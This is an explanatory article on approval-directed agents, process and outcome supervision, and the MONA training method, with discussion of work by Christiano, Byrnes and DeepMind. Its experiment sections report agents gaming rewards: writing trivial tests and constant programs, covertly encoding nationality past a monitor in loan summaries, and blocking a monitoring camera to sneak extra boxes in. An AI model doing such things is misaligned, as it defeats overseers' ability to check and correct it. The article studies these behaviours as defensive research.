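# Approval-directed agents, process supervision and outcome-based training of reasoning models

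## Three ways to reward a model that works in steps

Approval-directed training, process supervision and outcome-based training are three ways to give feedback to an AI model that carries out a task in several steps. In approval-directed training, an overseer (a person, a model or both) scores each action by how useful it looks likely to be. Process supervision scores the intermediate steps of a solution, such as the lines of a calculation. Outcome-based training scores only the end product, for example by checking whether the final number matches the answer key or the finished program passes its tests.

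Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents in 2014. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task, training models on school arithmetic problems. Outcome rewards became central in 2024 and 2025 with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason at length from rewards for correct final answers. What that success means for approval-directed agents and process supervision is disputed.

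### Learning from reward

The models discussed here are language models, programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning changes such a model by letting it act, scoring what it did, and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bista (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that, unlike in learning by example, the learner usually never sees the correct action. It gets a score after acting, and its actions affect what it encounters next.

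The reward is a number that scores the model's behaviour. The policy is the rule that turns the current situation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations, actions and rewards in a run. A step is one unit of behaviour within a trajectory, ending when the model receives a score or a response from its environment. A step can be a line of a proof, a turn of a conversation or a tool call, such as running a program.

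Training usually aims at the sum of the rewards from an action onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The sum includes later rewards because the benefits of a good action can come late. Bista gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage and is low on battery. Hovering over a crowd brings the most immediate reward, but leaving to recharge brings more over the whole mission. If γ is 0, every term after the first is zero, so only the immediate reward counts.

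Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its working, called its chain of thought. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts the length of one reasoning run at about 500 tokens for easy arithmetic and 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Models that work as agents, using tools and responding to the results, produce even longer runs. In one reported set-up for repairing software, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

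If the only reward comes at the end of a run, the training method has to determine which earlier actions deserve credit for it, a problem called credit assignment. The crude solution is to give every token the same credit. This works tolerably on short runs but becomes less informative as runs get longer. Zhang notes that in a failed run, one wrong tool call at turn three gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

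### Reward hacking

A reward is a stand-in for what the designers want, and a model can score well without doing what they want. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. They divide reward hacking into two kinds.

Single-step reward hacking needs only one bad action. A chatbot that tells users what they already believe, because users rate agreement highly, does this separately in each reply. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, in a hypothetical case from Uesato and colleagues, an assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction nudges its users, over many conversations, towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and then satisfies them. The nudging is rewarded only through the later ratings.

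David Lindner, who co-wrote *MONA*, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that he worries significantly more about multi-step reward hacking than the single-step kind in future systems. Ten steps offer more ways to deceive an overseer than one. Over a long run, moves that each look only slightly odd can also lead to situations that people don't understand, where they may fall back on trusting the measured score. This was a forecast, and he declined to put a number on it.

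### Three questions behind the labels

The usual names for these designs are poor guides to what they involve, and "process-based supervision" is the most misleading. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reports in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that he misread what the writer Holden Karnofsky meant by the phrase, and that it took a 7,000-word comment thread to sort out. On his eventual reading, Karnofsky's version depends on never passing training signals back through a period in which the AI acts on the world and the consequences play out. Under this version, an AI could think unobserved for five hours and then propose an email, provided it had no contact with the outside world in the meantime. That is hard to reconcile with *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post by the research organisation Ought that Karnofsky had cited, which describes systems built from task decompositions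 that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning.

Three separate questions clear up most of the muddle.

Training can reward a model for an action, a step of reasoning or a final result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* distinguishes outcome supervision, which gives feedback on a final result, from process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a chain of thought. In school mathematics, the model's only actions are its steps of reasoning, so rewarding actions and rewarding steps of reasoning are the same thing. They differ once a model can also send emails or run code.

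What does the score rest on? An overseer can forecast how useful an action will be, or can wait and observe what it led to. Ought's 2022 example is an adviser on business decisions. One version learns from actual returns and so favours decisions that look good in hindsight; another imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. Scoring each step does not settle the matter. A person who rates a line of reasoning, as Uesato and colleagues point out, may be judging the line itself or may be deferring to how the solution turned out. (Checking whether a line of algebra is correct is not quite a forecast of usefulness, but it does not wait for consequences either.)

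The optimisation horizon determines how many later rewards count towards an earlier action. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts all of them, with or without discounting. Myopic optimisation has a horizon of one step, so only an action's immediate reward counts towards it, as if the discount factor γ were 0.

| Design | What earns the score | What the score rests on | Later rewards that count for an earlier action |
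|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed training | One action | The overseer's forecast of its usefulness | None |
| Process supervision | Each step of a solution | Usually a judgement of the step itself; in some versions, how the solution turned out | None in some versions, all in others |
| Outcome-based training | The final result | Observation of that result | The final reward reaches every earlier step |

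The middle row covers varied methods, and the differences between them matter. Uesato and colleagues argued that process-based feedback removes the incentive to tamper with later feedback, since a change in a user's future preferences would not affect the reward for the action that caused it. That condition holds in one of their training methods, in which the model proposed 96 candidates for the next line, a second model scored them, and the method kept the best one, selecting each line separately. Farquhar and colleagues object that step scores do not necessarily prevent reward hacking if training still passes later rewards back in the standard way. The model then learns a process that looks good and also leads to a high final reward, by whatever means. The two positions are compatible because Uesato and colleagues had a horizon of one step in mind, while the objection concerns process supervision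 with a long horizon.

The title *MONA* stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic because its horizon is one step. The approval is non-myopic because each action's score is an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects. The method still allows for planning ahead, but the overseer has to supply the foresight.

### An example with invented numbers

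Suppose a developer wants a program that counts the items in a list, but has no independent way to check the result. The model therefore works in two steps. It first writes tests, which an overseer reads and scores. It then writes the program, and its score for this step is the share of its own tests that the program passes. Farquhar and colleagues ran a real experiment with this structure, but all the numbers below are invented.

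The model can write easy tests that all use an empty list as input and expect the answer 0. These tests are correct, but a program that always returns 0 will pass them. Or the model can write thorough tests with lists of many lengths, and a serious attempt at the program will fail some of them.

| | Step one: tests | Step two: program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

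Training on the sum of the step rewards favours the easy tests, by 1.6 to 1.5. The overseer gave the thorough tests a higher score at step one, but the easy tests gain more than that difference at step two. An outcome reward alone, based only on the finished program, favours the easy tests by a wider margin, 1.0 to 0.7. Myopic optimisation compares only the step-one scores, so it favours the thorough tests, 0.8 to 0.6. This requires the overseer to find the easy tests a little worse, but not to notice the trick.

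A discount factor γ adjusts the weight of later rewards gradually. Easy tests earn more reward when 0.6 + 1.0γ > 0.8 + 0.7γ, or when γ is above two thirds. Shortening the horizon by lowering γ gives no protection until γ falls below that threshold, and in a real task nobody knows what the threshold is.

The effect of a short horizon depends on the other parts of the set-up. If the overseer scores the tests by running the rest of the task and counting how many the program passes, instead of reading them, the step-one scores become 1.0 for easy tests and 0.7 for thorough ones. Myopic optimisation now picks the easy tests as well. The horizon is still one step, but the score now depends on the outcome.

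If the overseer instead checks only that each test is correct, both sets get the same score and training favours neither. Filan pressed Lindner on this weakness, since easy tests are also the shortest to write and a model might drift towards them anyway. Lindner replied that the model that did the scoring in the experiment was instructed to check correctness but probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, much as a human reader would. His team had not tried scoring for correctness alone. The protection therefore depends on the overseer having at least a slight preference for the better first step.

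The model can also cheat within a single step, which a one-step horizon does not prevent. Given thorough tests, it can write a program that lists each test input and returns the expected output, which would raise the step-two score from 0.7 to 1.0 without solving the problem. Myopic optimisation fully rewards this single-step reward hacking. It occurred in the real experiment, and the researchers countered it with a penalty on long programs.

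In the final case, the developer has a good set of hidden tests that the model neither writes nor sees. The program that always returns 0 now fails nearly all of them, so an outcome reward favours the genuine program without any overseer. The outcome reward went wrong in the original set-up because the model influenced the check.

### Three answers to the rise of checkable rewards

Much depends on how good the check is, and in 2024 and 2025 developers built their reasoning models around checks. A verifiable reward is an outcome reward that a computer calculates automatically by matching an answer, running tests or using a proof checker. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards among the standard components of reasoning training. Three accounts of how this affected short-horizon approval training are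 worth testing, and each can be true of different tasks.

The shift to outcome-based training may have made the need for shorter reward horizons more urgent. Final rewards now cover dozens of turns, so training can reinforce a preparatory step for its later payoff. The need is more urgent only if models trained on outcomes learn exploits that really need two or more steps, overseers miss those exploits, and a shorter horizon removes them without unacceptable drawbacks.

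Approval training may have become less practical. An answer key takes almost no effort to consult, whereas a 64-turn run needs 64 judgements, which can also require expertise. In Uesato and colleagues' example of computer chip layout, a developer can train on measured power consumption and chip area, but would need detailed design knowledge to judge each placement. A model that learns only strategies whose value its overseer can see may also miss good ones that nobody foresaw. Approval training becomes more practical if overseers, including AI overseers, become cheap and accurate enough to do the scoring.

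Another possibility is that approval training has become partly redundant. When a check is reliable and complete, outcome feedback is usually the right choice, as Uesato and colleagues concluded in 2022. When the check is unreliable or incomplete, a short horizon adds nothing if the exploits that models actually learn fit inside one step. Developers may be able to catch exploits that span several steps by reading the chain of thought, as long as it remains a fair guide to what the model is doing and why, a property called monitorability. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their own method was "probably unnecessary" for the systems of the time, and advised more monitoring first. They did not expect that advice to last, because a capable model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against a monitor can learn to hide the unwanted behaviour from it.

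## Approval-directed agents: choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

When Paul Christiano wrote *Approval directed agents* (2014), most people working on AI safety assumed that advanced machines would pursue goals, and asked how to give them goals that people could accept. He proposed an alternative in which a person called Hugh oversees a machine called Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should give higher ratings to actions he expects to have better consequences.

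This is a decision rule, and it doesn't specify how to build an agent that follows it. In the easiest case Christiano considered, a question-answering system estimates how Hugh would rate an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he had a few hours to decide. A short program goes through the possible actions and picks the one with the highest estimate. In a harder case, Arthur learns only from examples. Hugh rates some actions, and Arthur predicts his ratings of the rest. The harder case is closer to how developers train models now. Christiano thought this approach was promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

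He conceded at the outset that an ideal agent could do better than Arthur by taking actions whose results Hugh would welcome but could not have foreseen. In chess, the ideal agent would play good moves, whereas Arthur plays moves that Hugh would think are good. Arthur acts only when a decision looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be.

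Hugh might still want Arthur, because the ratings are mostly hypothetical. Arthur predicts them, so Hugh can oversee many such agents with little effort. The imagined Hugh can also think for longer than any real decision would allow, with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Hindsight is an odd inclusion, since it brings the outcome back into the score. Hugh can also rate very small decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program explores. If he thinks hard about each of billions of small choices, the whole system can become much smarter than he is.

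More thinking time is also risky, because a person who reflected for a very long time might come to care less about the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation. Christiano preferred a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, so that the answer would stay close to what the real Hugh believes and values.

### Why not give the machine a goal?

A machine with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake, and if the machine is sophisticated, the mistake could be very hard to fix. Bad starting beliefs or a bad decision theory can persist in the same way. Approval-direction requires designers to settle very little in advance. When something unforeseen happens, Arthur does whatever Hugh would most approve of at that point, which can include repairing Arthur's own reasoning.

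Christiano also thought that people could start with a simple agent and a simple overseer, whereas judging outcomes directly requires an overseer who can evaluate the entire future of the universe. The agent and overseer can become more capable together, provided that each overseer approves of a more capable successor and can recognise a real improvement.

His third reason was that mistakes would do little damage. Suppose Hugh is so apathetic that he evaluates actions only superficially. Arthur then works half-heartedly, and people soon notice, unless Hugh approves of actions that hide the problem. But an agent with a misspecified goal has its own reason to hide the problem. In *Act based agents*, which groups approval-direction with other designs that serve a user's short-term preferences, Christiano compares the range of tolerable errors to a massive crater around the right answer. Even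 a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that a user will not approve of an action that kills him. An agent whose errors fall within the tolerable range will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating him, which lets him correct the remaining errors.

This argument is weaker when a model trains on a tired person's actual ratings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which overseers who have lost track of the work approve quickly and accept any fluent explanation. Training on those approvals can then reinforce the conditions that weakened the overseers' judgement. An agent can also confine its bad behaviour to places it predicts an overseer is unlikely to inspect. Christiano's apathetic Hugh gets a lazy agent because Arthur has no motive to exploit Hugh's inattention, but training that rewards even careless approval can give a model that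 motive.

### The bridge

Even an attentive and well-informed Hugh can give ratings that lead Arthur into disaster. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. Crossing is best if the bridge will hold, and staying off is best if it won't. Arthur's expected rating is therefore 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying off, so he crosses. He would do the same at any risk of collapse below one half, because Hugh gives a 0 to both an unnecessary detour and a fatal crossing.

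Christiano proposed two remedies and thought Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can rate each action by how good a choice it was given what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He can also make the ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe crossing scores 1, a collapse scores 0, and staying off scores 0.995. The expected rating for crossing is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, now slightly lower than the rating for staying off.

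At a 1% risk of collapse, Arthur will stay off only if the penalty for too much caution is less than a hundredth of the penalty for a collapse. If Hugh gave staying off a 0.9, which looks like a mild penalty, Arthur would cross. An overseer who only says which action is best, or who is vague about how bad the worst result would be, doesn't give Arthur the information he needs.

The trouble arises because Hugh, the overseer, knows more than Arthur does, so making Hugh better informed does not fix it. Hugh has to understand what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities Arthur is considering.

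### Approval inside the agent

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and he might do this in a goal-directed way, for example by performing a calculation because it will improve his prediction. An agent whose behavior looks approval-directed could then still be pursuing goals internally. Christiano's answer was to apply the same rule to internal decisions, so that Arthur performs the calculation because Hugh would rate that choice highly.

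The difference shows up when Hugh makes mistakes, such as rating an action highly because he doesn't understand it. An agent that maximises his approval may find and take such actions, but an agent that is approval-directed internally would not look for them, because Hugh would not approve of a search for errors in his own ratings.

An approval-directed agent can't use approval to choose every step of its computation. Working out whether Hugh would approve requires the computer to move data around, and if each of those movements needed approval too, the process would never finish. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed programs also rest on instructions that the machine follows without reference to a goal. A harder problem is that many small decisions, each of which Hugh would approve of, can add up to a decision too subtle for him to understand. Christiano counted this as an advantage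 because it lets the whole system be more capable than Hugh, but it also means that Hugh might not approve of the whole even if he approves of every part. Christiano thought the most important question to pursue next was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without internal goals.

One way of building agents seemed to rule it out. A developer could treat candidate agents as black boxes, test how they behave and keep whichever scores best. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano gave three reasons why such a search would struggle to produce approval-direction:

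- Data on what people approve of is scarce.
- The developer has no control over how the winning agent works inside, and should expect it to be pursuing a goal, namely a high score on whatever measure guided the search.
- An agent that maximises approval in the tests need not do so elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness without making them reliable maximisers of it.

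He acknowledged that scarce data and unreliable behaviour outside the tests would also trouble anyone trying to instil a particular goal.

Outcome-based training resembles this search in that it reinforces whatever internal process leads to a passing result. But training gradually adjusts a single model, which has usually learned from human text first. Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) argues that algorithms which choose actions through reinforcement learning and search would tend to produce ruthless agents. He mostly excludes today's language models because he thinks imitation still supplies most of their power. The worry about internal goals also applies to reinforcement learning on an overseer's approval, which rewards a model for getting high ratings without specifying how it should think.

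Christiano later changed his mind and wrote, in a note added to the essay, that the black-box search could probably produce approval-directed agents. He thought the same of stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small repeated adjustments. His main priority became working out how to do this, or exactly what prevented it.

### Today's overseer judges tomorrow's plan

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, uses a comparison to explain why an agent that cares about Hugh's rating would not simply manipulate Hugh. Byrnes retells it in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). The comparison starts with wireheading, in which an agent gets a high score by tampering with whatever produces the score.

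| What the agent tries to maximise | How a plan to tamper fares |
|---|---|
| The number its scoring program will output | Well: rewriting the program raises the number |
| The present scoring program's evaluation of the plan | Badly: the program, not yet rewritten, sees no benefit |
| The rating a person will give | Well: deceiving or brainwashing the person raises the rating |
| The present person's evaluation of the plan | Badly: the person, not yet brainwashed, objects |

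Both repairs have the agent submit its plan to the current judge instead of predicting what a future judge will say. Demski calls tampering with the program the easy problem of wireheading and tampering with the person the hard problem. Approval-direction is a proposed solution to the hard problem.

Christiano's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* defines an action's rating as what Hugh would say if someone asked him about the action *instead of* carrying it out. This adds some protection, because an action can't raise its rating by changing Hugh's mind when the rating assumes the action never happens. But Hugh still needs a description of the action, and a clever description could mislead him.

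Byrnes finds a human parallel in pride. In his example, Alex admires someone who prizes honesty. Alex could win that person's approval by faking honesty, but when he considers doing so, he imagines how appalled the person would be, and the plan loses its appeal. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a powerful general intelligence can work this way. It is weaker evidence that such an intelligence would be safe, since he grants that other motives may outweigh Alex's pride and lead him to fake honesty anyway.

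### The stand-in and the ceiling

A human overseer cannot evaluate every plan an AI considers as it plans. Byrnes estimates that a single human in daily life considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that useful amounts of AI work would require billions or trillions of evaluations. The AI would also express its plans in terms of its own model of the world, which people may be unable to read. A learned model of the overseer therefore has to evaluate the plans instead. The first of the two difficulties Byrnes takes from Demski is that this model's judgments may differ from the real overseer's.

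Small errors in the stand-in might be harmless if the agent considered only a few ordinary plans, but an agent that searches through a great many will tend to find the ones that the stand-in overrates. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) applies a learned approval model to MONA, the short-horizon training method that Farquhar and colleagues developed from related ideas. The paper states, "Learned approval does not solve oversight," and describes the remaining engineering problem as building approval models that are reliable and keep enough foresight to be useful.

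Byrnes raised a related doubt later in 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. Suppose an AI learns to value the approval of a person named Hugh. Hugh may sometimes have approved when honesty wasn't involved, but he always expressed his approval. Byrnes expects the AI to learn to come across as honest before it learns to be honest, because the impression it makes is what predicts Hugh's immediate reaction. Developers could try to lock in good motives before the AI discovers sneaky ones, but he doubts that the good ones would come first. If he is right, the stand-in could be wrong from the beginning, even without later drift.

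The second difficulty is the ceiling that Christiano conceded in 2014. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a deliberately meaningless phrase. A learned copy of today's overseer wouldn't understand the phrase, so it couldn't evaluate the plan. A person who waits for the results can at least look at what the AI produced, but a judge used during planning has only its existing knowledge. Demski describes the same difficulty as one of competing with systems that plan ahead freely. How much the ceiling limits present systems is a separate, practical question.

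### Raising the ceiling

Christiano replied that the overseer can become more capable. An agent that thinks for a long time can oversee one slightly smarter than itself, which can then help to oversee the next. *Approval-directed bootstrapping* lets Hugh consult another instance of Arthur, which he also oversees, when he evaluates an action that Arthur proposes. Hugh gives ratings only occasionally, and these train a model of his judgement. As Arthur improves, Hugh gets better help, so Arthur learns from a more capable overseer. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the result as a hierarchy of approval-directed agents that makes the approvals of the human at the top more accurate.

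For this to work, Hugh has to be able to keep up with the systems he oversees, and *Act based agents* requires rough intellectual parity. Christiano thought it would be fine for a person to need a few days to understand a decision that an AI makes in seconds, and a user could delegate the job to people he trusts. Hugh would ask his assistants to explain Byrnes's nanotechnology plan in terms he knows. If they failed, the agent would not act on it. That is safe, but it limits the agent to ideas that can be explained to Hugh. The scheme also has the problem that it relies on a learned model of Hugh's judgement, which is an unreliable substitute for the judgement itself.

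Christiano developed the idea into a family of methods called iterated distillation and amplification (the "IDA" in Byrnes's title). In amplification, a person works with copies of the current model as assistants. In distillation, developers train a new model to reproduce what that team can do, and the cycle repeats. Byrnes has always been sceptical that any of these algorithms would work very well, or produce AI powerful enough to matter much to the danger from superintelligence.

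Byrnes gives part of his reasoning in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). His example is a program that starts out playing an Atari game at random and improves over a million rounds by changing its own weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A second network is trained to predict the program's moves, and its weights are then frozen. Byrnes argues that the frozen network can't imitate the program's *learning*, because it would have to reproduce with fixed weights what a long series of weight changes does. Likewise, he thinks a language model can imitate a person today, or the same person after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the years of learning in which someone builds a field absent from the training data. On this view, a team of imitated humans would lack the ability that lets real humans raise the limit of what they can do.

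Commenters on the post objected that a model can write down its new ideas and build on them. Byrnes replied that the model would read each note with the same frozen weights, and so with no better understanding than before. Even if he is right, his argument applies to imitation with fixed weights, not to reinforcement learning on approval, where developers keep updating the model's weights with an overseer's scores. The argument also doesn't count against letting the present overseer judge the plan, which is the part of Christiano's proposal that Byrnes wants to rescue. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether that part can lead all the way to safe and beneficial AI.

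## Myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval

MONA is a training method, built on Christiano's idea, that combines a one-step horizon with an overseer's far-sighted approval. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to address reward hacking that nobody notices. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by spotting it and changing the reward, but this stops working once a model finds strategies that people can't follow. The researchers compare the strategies people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight, which better oversight would widen. MONA instead removes the model's incentive to leave that area.

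In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues explain that their case for the method assumes that a single action is easier to evaluate than a long series of them, and that an exploit confined to one action usually does less harm. A developer who doubts either assumption has little reason to use MONA.

### From the full horizon to a single step

Let s₁ be the model's current situation and a₁ the action it takes there, with s₂ and a₂ for the next step, and so on. The reward for taking action a in situation s is r(s, a), and γ is again the discount factor.

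| Method | What training tries to maximise when it adjusts a₁ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The expected value of r(s₁, a₁) + γr(s₂, a₂) + γ²r(s₃, a₃) + …, to the end of the run |
| One-step optimisation | r(s₁, a₁) |
| MONA | rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + rᴬ(s₁, a₁) |
| Three-step version | The expected value of rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + γrᴵ(s₂, a₂) + γ²rᴵ(s₃, a₃) + rᴬ(s₄, a₄) |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected total reward, which is an average over the ways the run might go. It uses an average because later situations depend partly on chance and partly on what the model does next. One-step optimisation ignores rewards from later steps, so the model has no reason to do groundwork.

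MONA restores the incentive to take actions that help later steps by splitting the reward in two. The instantaneous reward rᴵ covers what an action achieves immediately, such as passing a test. The approval rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of the action's value for later steps. A single score can combine the two, as it did in the experiments with language models.

The approval can come from almost anything except the outcome: a person's judgement, an AI model applying written principles, the agent's own explanation of its action, or thousands of hours of research into the likely consequences. (When the researchers did base it on the outcome, by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result, multi-step reward hacking came back.)

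This method requires only a modest change to an existing training program. The developer records complete runs as usual, cuts each into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and applies the standard update.

The last row of the table shows an intermediate design, M-step optimisation, with a window of three steps. In the gridworld experiments described below, M is the number of steps in the window, so M = 1 is MONA. The paper's general formula uses a value of M one lower for the same window. Lowering γ makes later rewards fade gradually, whereas a window counts nearby rewards heavily and gives no direct weight to rewards beyond its edge. Those later rewards still have some indirect influence. Training adjusts the action at step two using rewards up to step four, and the action at step two affects the rewards that follow the action at step one. Farquhar and colleagues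 thought this influence was probably more benign than optimising for distant rewards directly, but hard to predict.

A longer window usually makes an agent more capable, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. A one-step agent takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. A two-step agent compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Lindner told Filan that examples like this had kept the team from proving strong general guarantees. A short-sighted agent will also make the first move of a long exploit by accident if that move happens to bring a high reward in the short run.

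### What the agent still has an incentive to control

The paper does prove a narrower result, about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could earn the agent a higher score. The researchers found these incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. The agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its present action to a reward that counts for that action.

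In ordinary reinforcement learning, causal paths run from the present action through every later situation to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of those situations and rewards. Under MONA, the paths stop at the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a later exploit, even one that would win undeserved approval at a later step. But it still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves the present action, for example by making a rater believe the action will turn out well.

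This describes what the training rewards, which is not always what the trained model does. Each step of a plan that ends in disaster might look best to the overseer. A model might also acquire goals that differ from its reward and take a single action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. Training under MONA gives it no incentive to do so, but Farquhar and colleagues admit that the kind of agent that does well in training might also think this way.

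Two further theorems concern the agent's capability. Suppose the approval for each action equals the total reward an expert could expect by carrying on from there. An agent that optimises perfectly under MONA will then earn at least as much reward as the expert. If the expert acts optimally, the agent will too. Both results are about measured reward, so they don't show that the agent will behave well if the reward itself is wrong.

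### Writing tests for its own program

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same step rewards for both. According to Rohin Shah, a senior author of the paper, the only difference was whether later rewards were credited to earlier actions. Any difference in the agents' behaviour would therefore be due to the optimisation horizon.

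The coding environment is the real version of the earlier example, which used invented numbers. For each simple Python problem, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. The environment had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. A fixed copy of the same model graded each test, giving 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. Each problem also came with ten to twenty reference tests that training never used.

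Across ten training runs with different random seeds, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a higher measured reward, but MONA produced programs that did better on the reference tests.

The agents began to behave differently before their scores diverged. For one problem, they had to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary agent tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent also tested sentences, single letters and a blank space. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later, the ordinary agent settled on programs that always returned the same value.

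The MONA agents also wrote easy tests by chance during training, but nothing reinforced them. Lindner's caveat that the grader probably gave slightly higher scores to more comprehensive tests still applies. The score for the tests also counted for a tenth as much as the score for the program, so the ordinary agent could give up a little reward at the first step to gain much more at the second. The length penalty made trivial programs even more attractive. These choices made the exploit easy to observe, but they also make the size of the effect a poor guide to what would happen in a commercial coding system.

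### Deciding on loans

In the loan environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The designers wanted decisions that ignored the applicant's nationality, but they constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer. They labelled each invented application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, reversed 30% of these labels at random, and then gave every applicant labelled "accept" one nationality and every applicant labelled "reject" another. Comparing income with expenses therefore gave the correct answer 70% of the time, while using nationality gave it every time.

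A monitor, another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, read the whole summary and penalised any reference to nationality, even an indirect one. The reward for the decision was 1 if it matched the label and −1 if it did not. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Over five seeds, MONA came close to that limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, which should be impossible without using nationality, yet its summaries received almost no penalty. To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, keeping the correct answer the same. The MONA agent's score hardly changed, but the ordinary agent's fell sharply because it had learned to write summaries that conveyed nationality without mentioning it.

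In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still didn't mention it, and still conveyed it covertly. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to bring up nationality before this training began. The experiment is good evidence that a later reward can teach a model to pass hidden information to itself, but much weaker evidence that pressure from a monitor makes a model hide the information.

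To test whether this was a multi-step exploit, the researchers gave the summaries to a frozen copy of the model and let it make the decisions. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was exploiting how any such reader would react to the summaries. Later, the agent outperformed the copy because its two steps had become coordinated.

Filan pointed out that under MONA the second step still earns reward for matching the label, so the agent should learn to use any accidental trace of nationality in the summary. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak, or the model not good enough at decoding, and said that harder optimisation might change the result. MONA never rewarded the model for including relevant facts, but Lindner said the summaries were still useful because the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat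 nearly everything. He would expect performance to drop with long documents and short summaries, unless the overseer also approved of including relevant information.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment is a 4×4 grid, simple enough that the researchers could vary the horizon from one step to fifty. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, minus 0.01 for every step it takes. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes in.

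To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed an ideal policy that delivers one box and stops. The approval for an action reflected this policy's expected performance from that point on. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because the ideal policy would never take advantage of a blocked camera.

With a one-step horizon, the agent delivered one box. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this takes few moves and eventually from almost everywhere. In versions where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the view, it started cheating only at longer horizons. The researchers point out that in a real task, nobody knows how many steps the easiest exploit takes.

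They then added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. The one-step agent failed at the task more often, but a longer horizon compensated for the noise. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to discover the exploit. Speaking to Filan, Lindner gave five to fifteen steps as a rough example of such a range. The range narrows as the overseer gets worse, because the agent has to look further ahead to do the task, while the number of steps needed to reach the exploit stays the same.

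Tests with a neural network gave the same contrast. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports that the rate of reward hacking in the released data was 91.5% under ordinary reinforcement learning and zero under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also started one agent from a policy that always cheated, and training with MONA removed the cheating. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from ever trying the exploit.

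### How far the experiments reach

The language-model tasks have two steps, one to set up the exploit and one to collect the reward. They show that cutting the link between the steps removes an exploit that depends on it, but they can't show whether an overseer's approval is good enough to guide an agent through sixty turns of software repair, or whether small errors in approval add up along the way. The gridworld has more steps, but its agent has no language, no knowledge of people and very few possible actions.

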